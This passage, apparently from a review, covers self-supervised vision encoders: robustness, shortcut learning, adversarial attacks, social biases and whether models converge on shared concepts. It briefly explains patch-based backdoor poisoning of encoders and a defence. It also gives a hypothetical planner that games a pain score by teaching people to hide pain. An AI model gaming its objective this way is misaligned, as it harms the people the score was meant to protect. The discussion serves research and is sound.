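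DINOv3, the successor to DINO, has about 7 billion parameters. A student network receives small or partly masked crops of a picture and learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy that receives larger crops, so the method is closely related to latent prediction. *DINOv3* (2025) fits linear probes to ordinary ImageNet photographs and then applies them to other kinds of picture. PE-core and SigLIP 2 learned from pictures with captions.

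| Encoder | ImageNet (%) | Artistic versions (%) | Sketches (%) | Difficult photographs (%) | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| PE-core | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 | 22.7 |

DINOv3 beat its predecessor by only about 1 point on ordinary photographs, but by 10 points on artistic versions and nearly 13 on difficult photographs. It also had the lowest error on corrupted pictures, such as blurred or noisy ones. These results show that an encoder trained without captions can be about as robust as the best ones trained with them. The training objective may not be the reason, though, since DINOv3 is several times larger than the other two models and learned from different pictures.

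### Damaged video

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues ran a similar comparison for video in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026). They froze encoders of equal size and fitted the same kind of probe to each. The table shows their results on films of kitchen activities. The last two columns show what share of its accuracy each encoder kept when the researchers corrupted the picture or blanked out blocks of the film.

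| Encoder | What it learned to predict | Accuracy on clean films (%) | Kept after corruption (%) | Kept with blocks missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | representations | 79.2 | 87 | 86 |
| V-JEPA 2 | representations | 74.7 | 86 | 71 |
| V-JEPA | representations | 64.3 | 87 | 57 |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 54.0 | 81 | 54 |
| VideoPrism | masked content, plus matching captions | 34.1 | 66 | 30 |

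The evidence for latent prediction is stronger on corrupted video than on video with missing blocks. The original V-JEPA learned from about a tenth as much data as V-JEPA 2 and handled corrupted video equally well, but with blocks missing it kept hardly more of its accuracy than VideoMAEv2 did. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 share a design and an objective, so the extra data probably explains most of V-JEPA 2's lead when blocks are missing. Alrasheed and colleagues instead credit the advantage to predicting representations rather than pixels.

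A stable representation may still be a poor one. VideoPrism's representations of clean and corrupted films were the most similar of any encoder's, with a cosine similarity of 0.994 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction), but VideoPrism lost the most accuracy. It also did badly on clean films, so the test may not have suited it.

The differences carried over to planning. Alrasheed and colleagues attached the same small predictor and planner to each encoder and had a simulated robot try to open a drawer and close a door. With corrupted or partly hidden input, the robot succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts with V-JEPA 2.1, 12 with VideoPrism and 1 with VideoMAEv2. The researchers could not equalise the encoders' training data, resolution or clip length, and they present the results as consistent with an effect of the training objective, not as proof of one.

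### Unfamiliar homes

A change of place can reduce an encoder's accuracy more than a change of weather. *DINOv3* reports that its encoder's accuracy was 90.9 per cent on photographs from high-income households and 69.6 per cent on those from low-income households. Accuracy was 90.7 per cent on photographs from Europe and 76.7 per cent on those from Africa. The income gap was 21.3 points, compared with 23.1 points for DINOv2.

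*STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well models generalise, found the opposite trend across a range of models. On 1,600 photographs from homes with monthly incomes between $210 and $1,841, accuracy improved more for the richer households as models got better. Both results can be right, since they cover different models. Better encoders don't come close to removing the gap in either case.

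### Cows on sand

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut. Suppose a training set has 100 cows, 95 on grass and 5 on sand, and 100 camels, 95 on sand and 5 on grass. A program that calls every animal on grass a cow and every animal on sand a camel gets 190 of the 200 right, or 95 per cent, but it gets every cow on sand wrong. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of animal and background where the program does worst, which is zero in this example.

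The Waterbirds test works in the same way. Most of its waterbirds appear in front of water and most of its landbirds in front of land. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A²*, fitted linear probes to frozen DINOv2 encoders of several sizes:

| Encoder and probe | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary probe | 88.7 | 72.7 |
| Small, probe fitted to balanced groups | 92.4 | 90.4 |
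| Largest, ordinary probe | 97.8 | 92.8 |
| Largest, probe fitted to balanced groups | 98.1 | 96.4 |

The first two rows use the same encoder, so its representation must already have contained most of the information needed to recognise the birds. The ordinary probe relied partly on the background because the background predicted the label well in the examples used to fit it. The shortcut came mainly from those labels rather than from the encoder's unlabelled training. But balancing the groups requires someone to record the background of each picture, and people can do this only for cues they already suspect.

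Waterbirds is also fairly easy for current encoders. On a harder version of Spawrious, an image dataset with misleading backgrounds, the largest encoder's worst-group accuracy was 52.4 per cent with an ordinary probe and 73.9 per cent with a balanced one.

Rammohan and colleagues found that larger self-supervised encoders recognise objects better but put less of their attention on them. They measured the share of an encoder's attention (the weight it gives to each part of a picture) that fell inside a box drawn around the bird in the picture. The share was 76.7 per cent for the smallest DINOv3 encoder tested and 57.7 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter one. In a matched comparison, a network trained on labels located objects poorly, although it differed from the small DINO encoder only in its training objective. Learning without labels therefore seems to help a network find the main object,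 even though the objective doesn't refer to objects.

Their remedy uses a small encoder to choose where to crop a picture and a large one to represent the crops. Without background labels, it raised the largest encoder's worst-group accuracy from 92.8 to 95.3 per cent on Waterbirds and from 52.4 to 64.6 per cent on the harder Spawrious test. But on a set of pictures of animals in new surroundings, accuracy on the worst class fell from 75.9 to 70.8 per cent. The method assumes that the foreground object is what matters, so it can't remove a misleading cue on the object itself.

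### Why the background stays in

Training without labels doesn't inherently favour features of a cow over features of the grass around it. When a model learns to predict hidden parts of an image, the visible parts of the cow help it predict the rest of the cow, and the visible grass helps it predict hidden grass. Training an encoder to give two crops of the same photograph matching representations also encourages it to record the grass, since both crops often contain some. Labels at least encourage an encoder to record whatever distinguishes cows from camels in the training images, though this may be the grass rather than the animals.

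*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how captions affect what a model learns. It compared DINO, which uses no captions, with CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, after training both on the same pictures with the same network design. The two had similar accuracy on ImageNet, but DINO responded more to colour and style, and CLIP more to kinds of object and to written text. CLIP learns from what people choose to mention in captions.

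The network's design can also add misleading cues. *INSID3* (2026) found that DINOv3 often gives similar representations to patches at the same place in two pictures, even when the patches show different things. The effect was much weaker in DINOv2. Removing the part of the representation that records position made it considerably easier to match corresponding parts of different objects.

### How an easy feature crowds out a useful one

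Contrastive learning can also leave a useful feature out. A common form of its loss is

L = −log[exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(sᵢ/τ)]

where s⁺ is a picture's similarity to its partner (another distorted copy of the same original), the sᵢ are its similarities to all the candidates, including the partner, and τ is a small constant that exaggerates differences. If n candidates match equally well and the rest match far less well, the loss is about ln n.

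Suppose an encoder must find the other copy of an image among 256 candidates. Each candidate is a handwritten digit with a random number between 0 and 1,023 hidden in an extra colour channel, and both copies of an original carry the same number. An encoder that recognises only digits narrows the choice to about 26 candidates, for a loss of about 3.3. One that reads only the hidden number usually finds the matching copy, for a loss of about 0.16. Learning the digits as well can then lower the loss by at most 0.16, so training does little to make the encoder learn them, even though they are the only thing a person would want it to learn.

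Researchers call this feature suppression. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) reports an experiment of this kind in which suppression got worse when the hidden numbers had more binary digits and less severe when the representations had more dimensions. The paper also proves that an easy but irrelevant feature can suppress the useful one when the representation has too few dimensions.

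Training for longer or reaching a lower loss does not reliably stop an encoder from relying on shortcuts. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) showed that an encoder can minimise the loss while ignoring some useful features, and that changing the pairs and candidates changes which features it learns. For example, if two copies of an image of digits share a hidden number, the encoder can match them by that number alone. If the copies carried different hidden numbers, it would have to learn the digits. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) describes training in stages, with each stage adding features the earlier ones missed.

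### Human judgement without labels

Developers choose what the encoder learns to ignore by choosing the pairs. They usually make a pair by cropping one photograph twice and altering the colours of each crop. If the encoder has to give both crops the same representation, it learns to disregard colour and position. That helps it recognise a car in any paint, but a machine that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones has to use colour. The mathematical finding that joint embedding works only when the distortions resemble the irrelevant noise also shows that the pairs have to suit the task.

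Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Perceive "Where"*, argue that ordinary crops teach encoders to ignore too much about where things are. They added a second task in which the network sees two crops and predicts the position and size of one relative to the other:

L = L_base + 0.1‖p̂ − p‖² + 0.1‖ŝ − s‖²

Here p and s are the true relative position and size, and p̂ and ŝ are the predictions. The program that made the crops supplies the position and size, so nobody has to label them. Shen and colleagues report better recognition of corrupted pictures, artistic versions and sketches, and better depth estimates. Being more sensitive to where parts lie thus helped the encoders recognise objects in new styles.

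*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) describes a way to make an encoder rely less on backgrounds. An image generator put each bird in front of several new backgrounds, and the encoder learned to give these versions matching representations. After fine-tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5 per cent, compared with 70.8 per cent for standard training. Using the same pictures without the matching step gave 89.6 per cent, so most of the gain came from other parts of the method. An earlier remedy had already reached 92.4 per cent, and the new method needs labels to find the bird and to balance the groups. The results therefore show that well-chosen pairs help, but not that an encoder can learn on its own to ignore backgrounds.

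In video, neighbouring frames can serve as the pairs. Treating them as two views of the same thing trains an encoder to ignore whatever changes between them. That includes camera noise and flickering leaves when the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, and may include a moving ball when they are ten seconds apart. A predictor can account for some of these changes, but people still choose the time between frames.

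People also choose the training images. DINOv2's developers curated a set of 142 million, and *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) concludes from their results that the set's quality mattered even more than its size. Even the matched comparisons on ImageNet involve human judgement, since people collected its photographs to illustrate named categories. An encoder trained without labels therefore still receives human guidance, though one trained on raw footage from a street camera would receive less.

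### Inputs altered to deceive

Çağatan and colleagues attacked seven self-supervised encoders and one label-trained encoder, all with the same ResNet-50 design and all trained on ImageNet. Some attacks altered each picture separately, and others used a single pattern for every picture. The table gives each encoder's accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over the attacks:

| Encoder | Before attack (%) | Under attack (%) |
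|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 40.5 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 |
| Label-trained | 76.1 | 34.5 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 |

Three of the seven self-supervised encoders were less accurate under attack than the label-trained one, although the paper describes all seven as consistently more robust. All eight encoders lost about half their accuracy. The differences narrowed considerably after fine-tuning and largely disappeared when the encoders were used in systems that outline or detect objects. None of the seven learned by masked prediction, so the results provide little evidence about masked autoencoders or JEPAs.

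Design details mattered more than the absence of labels. The first version of MoCo lost 71 per cent of its accuracy under attack, the second 52 per cent and the third 46 per cent. Çağatan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to extra layers that the developers added between the encoder and the loss function.

The main defence is adversarial training, which looks for harmful alterations during training and teaches the encoder to resist them. Without labels, it can look for the alteration that most increases the contrastive loss. According to Çağatan and colleagues, this makes encoders more robust but still works less well than adversarial training with labels.

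An attacker can also tamper with the training data, a particular concern when developers collect unlabelled pictures from the web without looking at them. In 2022 Aniruddha Saha and colleagues showed that adding a small patch to some of the pictures of one category can create a backdoor. The encoder learns to connect the patch with the category but works normally on pictures without it. A year later, Ajinkya Tejankar and colleagues used a poisoned encoder to find the suspicious pictures, removed them and trained again. Accuracy on pictures with the patch rose from 38.2 to 63.7 per cent, close to the 64.6 per cent of an encoder trained on clean data. Results like this apply to the kind of patch the defence was built to find, and an attacker who knows the defence may choose a different kind.

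### Stereotypes in unlabelled pictures

Nobody has to plant a misleading association if the data already contain it. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) adapted a psychological test of unconscious associations to image encoders. For each picture w of a man or woman, the test calculates

s(w) = average similarity to career pictures − average similarity to family pictures

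The effect size d is the average s for men minus the average s for women, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the pictures. If the averages are 0.20 and −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.25, d is 1. A positive d means that the encoder associates men with careers, relative to families, more than it does women.

Steed and Caliskan found eight known human biases in image encoders, from a preference for flowers over insects to biases about race and gender. They suggest that encoders can learn these biases from the stereotyped ways people appear in pictures on the web.

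The training method affects social biases as well as the data. *A study on the distribution of social biases* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) found that the number of biases varied with the type of self-supervised training, even though all the encoders used ImageNet. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) found that encoders trained on the same pictures could have opposite biases. In the test of whether light or dark skin is closer to pleasant pictures, BEiT scored 1.14 in favour of light skin and MSN scored 1.09 in favour of dark skin. All six encoders placed women closer to family than they placed men. Larger encoders tended to be less biased.

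Individual scores should be treated with caution, however. Four of the six encoders placed insects closer than flowers to pleasant pictures, the reverse of the human preference, though one did so only slightly. The scores may therefore partly reflect accidents of colour and composition in the test pictures, and a single score for race or gender could have the same problem. A bias that appears in every encoder, like the one about women and family, is harder to explain this way, but the pictures could still be responsible because all six encoders were tested on the same ones.

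Brinkmann and colleagues tried to reduce the gender bias by generating about 159,000 pictures in which men replaced women or vice versa, then training each encoder further on them. Balancing the pictures this way did not reliably reduce the bias by itself. The effect size fell from 0.65 to 0.45 for BEiT, but it barely changed for MoCo v3 (1.41 to 1.39) and rose slightly for a masked autoencoder (0.59 to 0.64).

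An association in a representation does harm only if a later readout uses it, and the strength of the association doesn't reliably predict whether one will. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) examined Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder whose representations contain information about patients' demographic groups. A diagnostic program could use this information as a shortcut. But neither the strength of the demographic encoding nor overall diagnostic accuracy reliably predicted whether diagnoses were equally accurate across groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) likewise found that larger vision-language models were more accurate on average, but the gaps between groups remained and sometimes widened. A hospital therefore has to measure errors separately for each group to know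 whether a system works equally well for all its patients.

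## Whether models come to share concepts with each other and with people

Encoders trained on the same pictures can learn opposite associations, as the tests on skin colour showed. Some researchers nonetheless expect such differences to fade as models improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported that as vision models and language models grow, they represent the distances between things in increasingly similar ways. They proposed that networks of all kinds are converging on one statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms.

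Their reasoning starts from what occurs together. If cows often stand on grass, then pictures of cows often contain grass, and the words "cow" and "grass" often appear in the same text. A standard measure of this is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Suppose that 10 per cent of scenes contain a cow, 40 per cent contain grass and 8 per cent contain both. If cows and grass occurred independently, only 4 per cent of scenes would contain both, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln(8/4), or about 0.69. An ideal contrastive learner arranges its representations so that the similarity between any two follows their PMI. If pictures and text give the same PMI values, a vision model and a language model should end up with the same arrangement.

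*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this argument assumes a one-to-one match between events and observations. Captions don't meet that condition, since "a cow in a field" fits thousands of different photographs. Ideal learners would agree exactly only if the two sources recorded the same things.

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth had already made a similar proposal that included people. A ball contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone across the lawn needs to know only its size, position and velocity to get out of its way. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most systems have short summaries of this kind, that most high-level human concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of learner will find them.

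These concepts would include the things people care about, which Wentworth calls the inputs to human values. If a model already had the human concept of injury, developers could find it in the representation and refer to it, instead of trying to define every kind of injury.

A reader's comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguishes a weaker version of the hypothesis, that useful abstractions exist, from a stronger one, that there is only one natural set of them. Developers could rely on a model sharing their concepts only if the stronger version were true. If only the weaker version were true, they would have to search among many useful concepts for those that match their own.

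### Counting shared neighbours

Much of the evidence comes from nearest-neighbour overlap. Suppose a picture model and a text model each place four things on a line:

| | Calf | Cow | Tractor | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Text model | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

In the picture model, the calf and the cow are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the tractor and the lorry. In the text model, the cow's nearest neighbour is the tractor, and the tractor's is the cow. The models therefore agree about the calf and the lorry and disagree about the other two, which gives an overlap of 0.5. With n items and k neighbours for each, the general formula is

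overlap = (1/n) Σ (number of shared neighbours of item i) / k

Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 1/3 here. The measure ignores distance, so moving the lorry from 9 to 900 in the text model would leave the overlap at 0.5.

Other measures compare all the distances or similarities at once. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two models' similarities match up to a constant factor. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis implies this stronger kind of agreement. So does the theorem about LeJEPA, because two encoders that both recover the hidden variables up to a rotation must produce the same distances.

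### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One cause is width. If two unrelated representations each spread evenly over d directions, their average similarity, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA) on n items, is d/(n − 1). With 1,024 items, that is about 0.10 for 100 directions and 0.49 for 500. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match well by luck.

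Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the data. They paired each picture with a random caption, found the best match between layers again, and repeated this many times. If τ is a score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. With a τ of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's ability (correlation 0.86). Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores showed no systematic increase with size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, but distances did not converge across models, even between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a more modest "Aristotelian"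 hypothesis, in which networks converge on which things are near each other.

The same pattern appeared in a comparison of language models with VideoMAE, which predicts pixels. Overlap grew with the language model's ability only for the two larger video encoders. A newer question is whether models that predict the results of actions also converge. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this question as largely unexplored.

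In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that the important difference is between relations and distances, not between near and far. They linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew with model ability after the correction. It grew much less when they scored shared links only by how similar their lengths were.

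### A correction that can reverse a trend

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied to both papers with *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of those that models shared. The measure of global structure used by You and colleagues was therefore mostly another count of nearest neighbours.

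Their objection to the correction concerns the layers. Suppose that two layers of a language model match a vision model as follows:

| | Raw CKA | Level reached by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Last layer | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The middle layer has the best raw score, 0.50. But after shuffling, the last layer usually has the best score, so τ is about 0.40 and the corrected score is 0.17. Correcting the middle layer alone would give 0.44. If the last layer's chance level rises quickly as models grow, the corrected score can fall even while the middle layers become more alike.

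Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or final layer in advance, the corrected trend did not change direction in any of the four families.

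This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it. Two of the model families had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. The results also depended on how the researchers scaled the representations before comparing them. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, another common scaling method changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. The growth of neighbour overlap, which both sides accept, is therefore also less secure.

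The agreement is also small. With 256 pictures and ten neighbours each, the typical overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.091, so they shared about one neighbour in eleven. With 16,384 pictures, the overlap was 0.0085. Both figures are above chance (0.039 and 0.0006), and the overlap fell at least partly because the test became stricter. In a small collection, a dog's ten nearest neighbours may include any animal, but in a large one they may all be dogs of the same breed in the same pose. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap was nearly stable, so the models agree mainly on broad groupings.

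Training can create differences in distance even between models that learn the same relations. Shi and colleagues proved this for a simplified case in which two contrastive learners see the same kind of data but minimise different losses. With enough data, they agree on the order of all distances. But where one learner has a squared distance of D, the other has

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a constant in the loss. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. Real vision and language models differ by more than this kind of stretching. Allowing for any stretch that kept the order of distances explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch than a straight-line adjustment did.

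### What agreement between models can show

Two models can agree because both have found the same structure in the world, or because both learned from similar records of it. People chose what to photograph and write about, so the way two models both group things may come from human habits. Models can also share a shortcut, such as using grass to recognise cows.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related objection from the philosophy of mind. Suppose an internal state appears whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. Correlation alone doesn't show whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents anything that looks like a dog. Finding the same state in a second model doesn't settle this either. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the rest of the system uses the state for.

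### Picking the odd one out

Psychologists often measure similarity by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Someone who picks the tractor from a dog, a fish and a tractor has judged the dog and the fish to be the most alike. Researchers can apply the same test to an encoder by calculating how similar its representations are for each pair of pictures. The picture outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time.

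Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used this test on several vision models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). They collected new judgements from 473 people, with five people for each set of three pictures, and counted how often a model picked the majority's choice. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

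| Pictures shown | Trained on labels (%) | DINOv2, no labels (%) | One person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 36.1 | 57.4 | 61.9 |
| All from one category | 46.0 | 57.7 | 65.9 |

The label-trained model did little better than guessing on pictures from three different categories. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their similar texture, colour or background. DINOv2 was the best of the original models on these pictures, so learning without labels was not the main problem. Label-trained models did about as well as people when two pictures came from one category and the third from another, as expected given that their training had taught them to separate categories.

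Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that models capture similarity between closely related things but miss broader relations, such as the one between dogs and fish. This describes the label-trained model better than DINOv2, which trailed people by 8 points on pictures from a single category and by about 5 points on pictures from different ones. The original DINO scored 62.9 per cent on pictures from a single category, close to the human figure, so models trained without labels also differ considerably from one another.

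### Teaching models human similarity

The researchers then trained the models to judge similarity more as people do. Collecting enough human judgements for this would have been expensive, so they built a teacher model.

1. They took SigLIP, an encoder trained on pictures with captions, and fitted a linear map from its representations to an existing collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. Its agreement with people on that kind of test rose from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent, where the estimated maximum was 66.7.
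2. The teacher judged 10 million sets of three ImageNet photographs. For each set it gave a probability that each pair was the most alike, so its answers also recorded how close the choice was.
3. Other models learned to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

When the pictures came from three different categories, the trained models agreed with people's majority choice 66 to 69 per cent of the time, more often than an individual person did. This is possible because majority choices are less erratic than individual ones. Training also made the models more uncertain about choices that took people longer, raising the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

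The training also improved performance on other tasks. When a probe was trained on one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose for every model when the test pictures showed different subtypes from the training pictures, and by up to 9.5 points on photographs that models tend to misclassify. A model that groups lizards with other animals is more likely to recognise an unfamiliar animal from one example.

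These gains came from human judgements and a teacher model that had learned from captions, so they are evidence that the original training left out something useful. They don't show that a model should copy people in everything. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgements may vary between cultures and that people make mistakes.

### Similar mistakes

In *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks*, Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about learning without labels. They trained two small networks of the same design on tiny pictures from 50 categories, one with labels and the other by contrastive learning. They then gave each network ten examples of each of 50 new categories and recorded which categories it confused. They grouped the most easily confused categories, and the resulting clusters matched human groupings, such as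 large carnivores, about equally well for both networks.

The contrastive network also made errors similar to people's. On a separate set of ten categories, the rank correlation between its errors and those of 2,750 people was 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the layer, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for the label-trained network. Networks with random weights reached about 0.5 to 0.65, so part of the resemblance comes from the network's design and the pictures. A second contrastive method matched human groupings much less closely in its deeper layers, so the result does not hold for every kind of self-supervised training.

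The two studies are compatible because they asked different questions. Wolves and lions look alike, so a network can confuse them as people do without having a concept of carnivores. But grouping a dog with a fish rather than a tractor requires recognizing a relation that is hardly visible in the pictures. Also, matching people as closely as a label-trained network does is a low standard, because Muttenthaler and colleagues' label-trained model did poorly.

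### Language models and brain recordings

Some researchers extend the Platonic hypothesis to brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as another view of the reality behind pictures and text, and argues that better models should resemble brains more closely.

To compare language models with human brains, researchers record people's brain activity while they listen to a story, and give a model the same words. They then fit a linear probe to predict the activity at each point in the brain from the model's internal numbers, and measure how well the predictions match the recording.

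Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, compared brain scans of 304 listeners with the representations of GPT-2, an early text predictor. At the best-matched points in the brain, the correlation was 0.23, about 60 per cent of the maximum possible given the noise in the scans. The fit improved by 23 per cent when they added GPT-2's representations of words up to eight places ahead, which the listeners had not yet heard. Training GPT-2 to predict its own representation of a word eight places ahead, a form of latent prediction, also improved the fit slightly in frontal and parietal areas. They took these results as support for predictive processing, with some parts of the brain predicting further ahead than others.

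Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offered another explanation for the fit. They compared 97 representations of language, taken from text predictors, translation systems and other programs, with scans of five people. Representations that were better at predicting the next word did fit the brain better, but so did those that were better at other things:

| What the representation is good for | Correlation with fit to the brain |
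|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.85 |
| Reconstructing the other representations | 0.86 |
| Reconstructing one from an English-to-German translator | 0.78 |

None of the five people spoke fluent German, so the last row doesn't show that their brains were translating the stories. Antonello and Huth think that a representation fits the brain when it contains many kinds of information about language, and that predicting words is one way to learn such a representation.

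They also compared GPT-2's 12 layers. The last layer was the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth fitted the brain scans better. The last layer explained nothing about the scans that the ninth did not. If some part of the brain represented predictions of the next word, the last layer should have had an advantage there.

This is evidence against one version of the theory. In another version, the brain could learn by prediction but represent something other than predictions, as GPT-2's ninth layer does. Antonello and Huth reply that this second version is too vague to test with such data. They accept that their results are not evidence against predictive processing, and claim only that the fit between language models and the brain is not evidence for it.

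### Hearing a word before it is spoken

Brain activity related to a word would be more direct evidence of prediction if it began before the listener heard the word. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein and colleagues used electrodes in the brain and found such activity up to 0.8 seconds before a word began.

However, the words of a story are not independent. Someone who hears "Statue of" will often hear "Liberty" next. A program could therefore connect brain activity with "Liberty" even if the brain represented only "Statue" and predicted nothing. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this could account for the earlier findings.

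A fixed list of numbers for each word and a description of the sound, neither of which can predict, both showed the same signs of prediction as the brain recordings when used in their place. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, adds that the usual statistical corrections for links between neighbouring words failed to remove the problem. This kind of recording therefore can't distinguish a brain that predicts from one that only represents what it has just heard, so the result leaves open whether brains predict.

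Even clear signs of prediction in the brain would not show that the brain learned by predicting. Gupta and Tabas (2026), in *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, trained small networks to recover the current notes of pieces by Bach from noisy versions. The training did not reward the networks for anticipating later notes. At moderate noise levels, a linear probe could still predict the next notes from a network's state better than a simple model given the exact current notes. The network's state also changed more when the music departed from the probe's prediction. Knowing what is likely to come next helps a listener make out a noisy sound, so a system trained only to perceive can also learn to predict.

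### The same concepts with different aims

A model could share all of people's concepts and still have different aims, just as a burglar thinks of a house in much the same terms as its owner but wants something different. Wentworth's phrase "inputs to human values" is consistent with this, because an input does not determine what a system does with it.

Suppose an encoder represents how much pain a person is in, and the weighted sum w·z of its representation z gives this amount. A planner that subtracts w·z from its score will favour actions that relieve pain, one that adds it will favour actions that cause pain, and one that omits it will be indifferent to pain. All three can use the same encoder, so their overlap and CKA would be perfect, and no comparison of their representations could tell them apart.

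A shared concept would still help developers who want the first planner, because they could find w with a few labelled examples instead of defining pain. But the concept would have to match the human one in the situations the planner seeks out, which may be unlike any in the tests. A sum fitted to ordinary scenes might measure pain by facial expressions, and the planner could then lower the sum by teaching people to hide their pain. Even with a perfect measure of pain, a plan that kept everyone under anaesthetic would score well unless the developers had also included the other things people care about in the score.

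## Whether acting on the world improves what prediction learns

A planner needs to know what its own actions would change, and a good forecaster may not know this. Suppose a camera films a barometer and the sky behind it for 100 days. The needle falls on 20 of those days, and a storm follows on 16 of them. The other 80 days bring only 4 storms. A model trained on the film can forecast storms well from the needle, whether the needle causes storms or falling air pressure causes both. To find out which, someone could push the needle down by hand on days chosen at random:

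| What causes the storms | Chance of a storm after the needle falls by itself | Chance after someone pushes it down |
|---|---|---|
| The needle | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Air pressure | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If air pressure causes the storms, a push does not change how often they occur, which is on 20 days in 100. The film contains no pushes, so it fits both explanations, and more film of the same kind would not help decide between them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) argues for similar reasons that video models need interventions, not just more clips.

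However, a film of someone else pushing the needle at random would also settle the matter. Whether the data contain interventions is therefore a separate question from whether the learner has to make them itself, though the two tend to be conflated in the argument from predictive processing.

### When recorded actions are enough

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) gives two conditions for learning the effects of actions from records. The records must contain enough examples of the relevant actions, and they must include every factor that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, for example, their records fail the second condition unless they show how sick each patient was.

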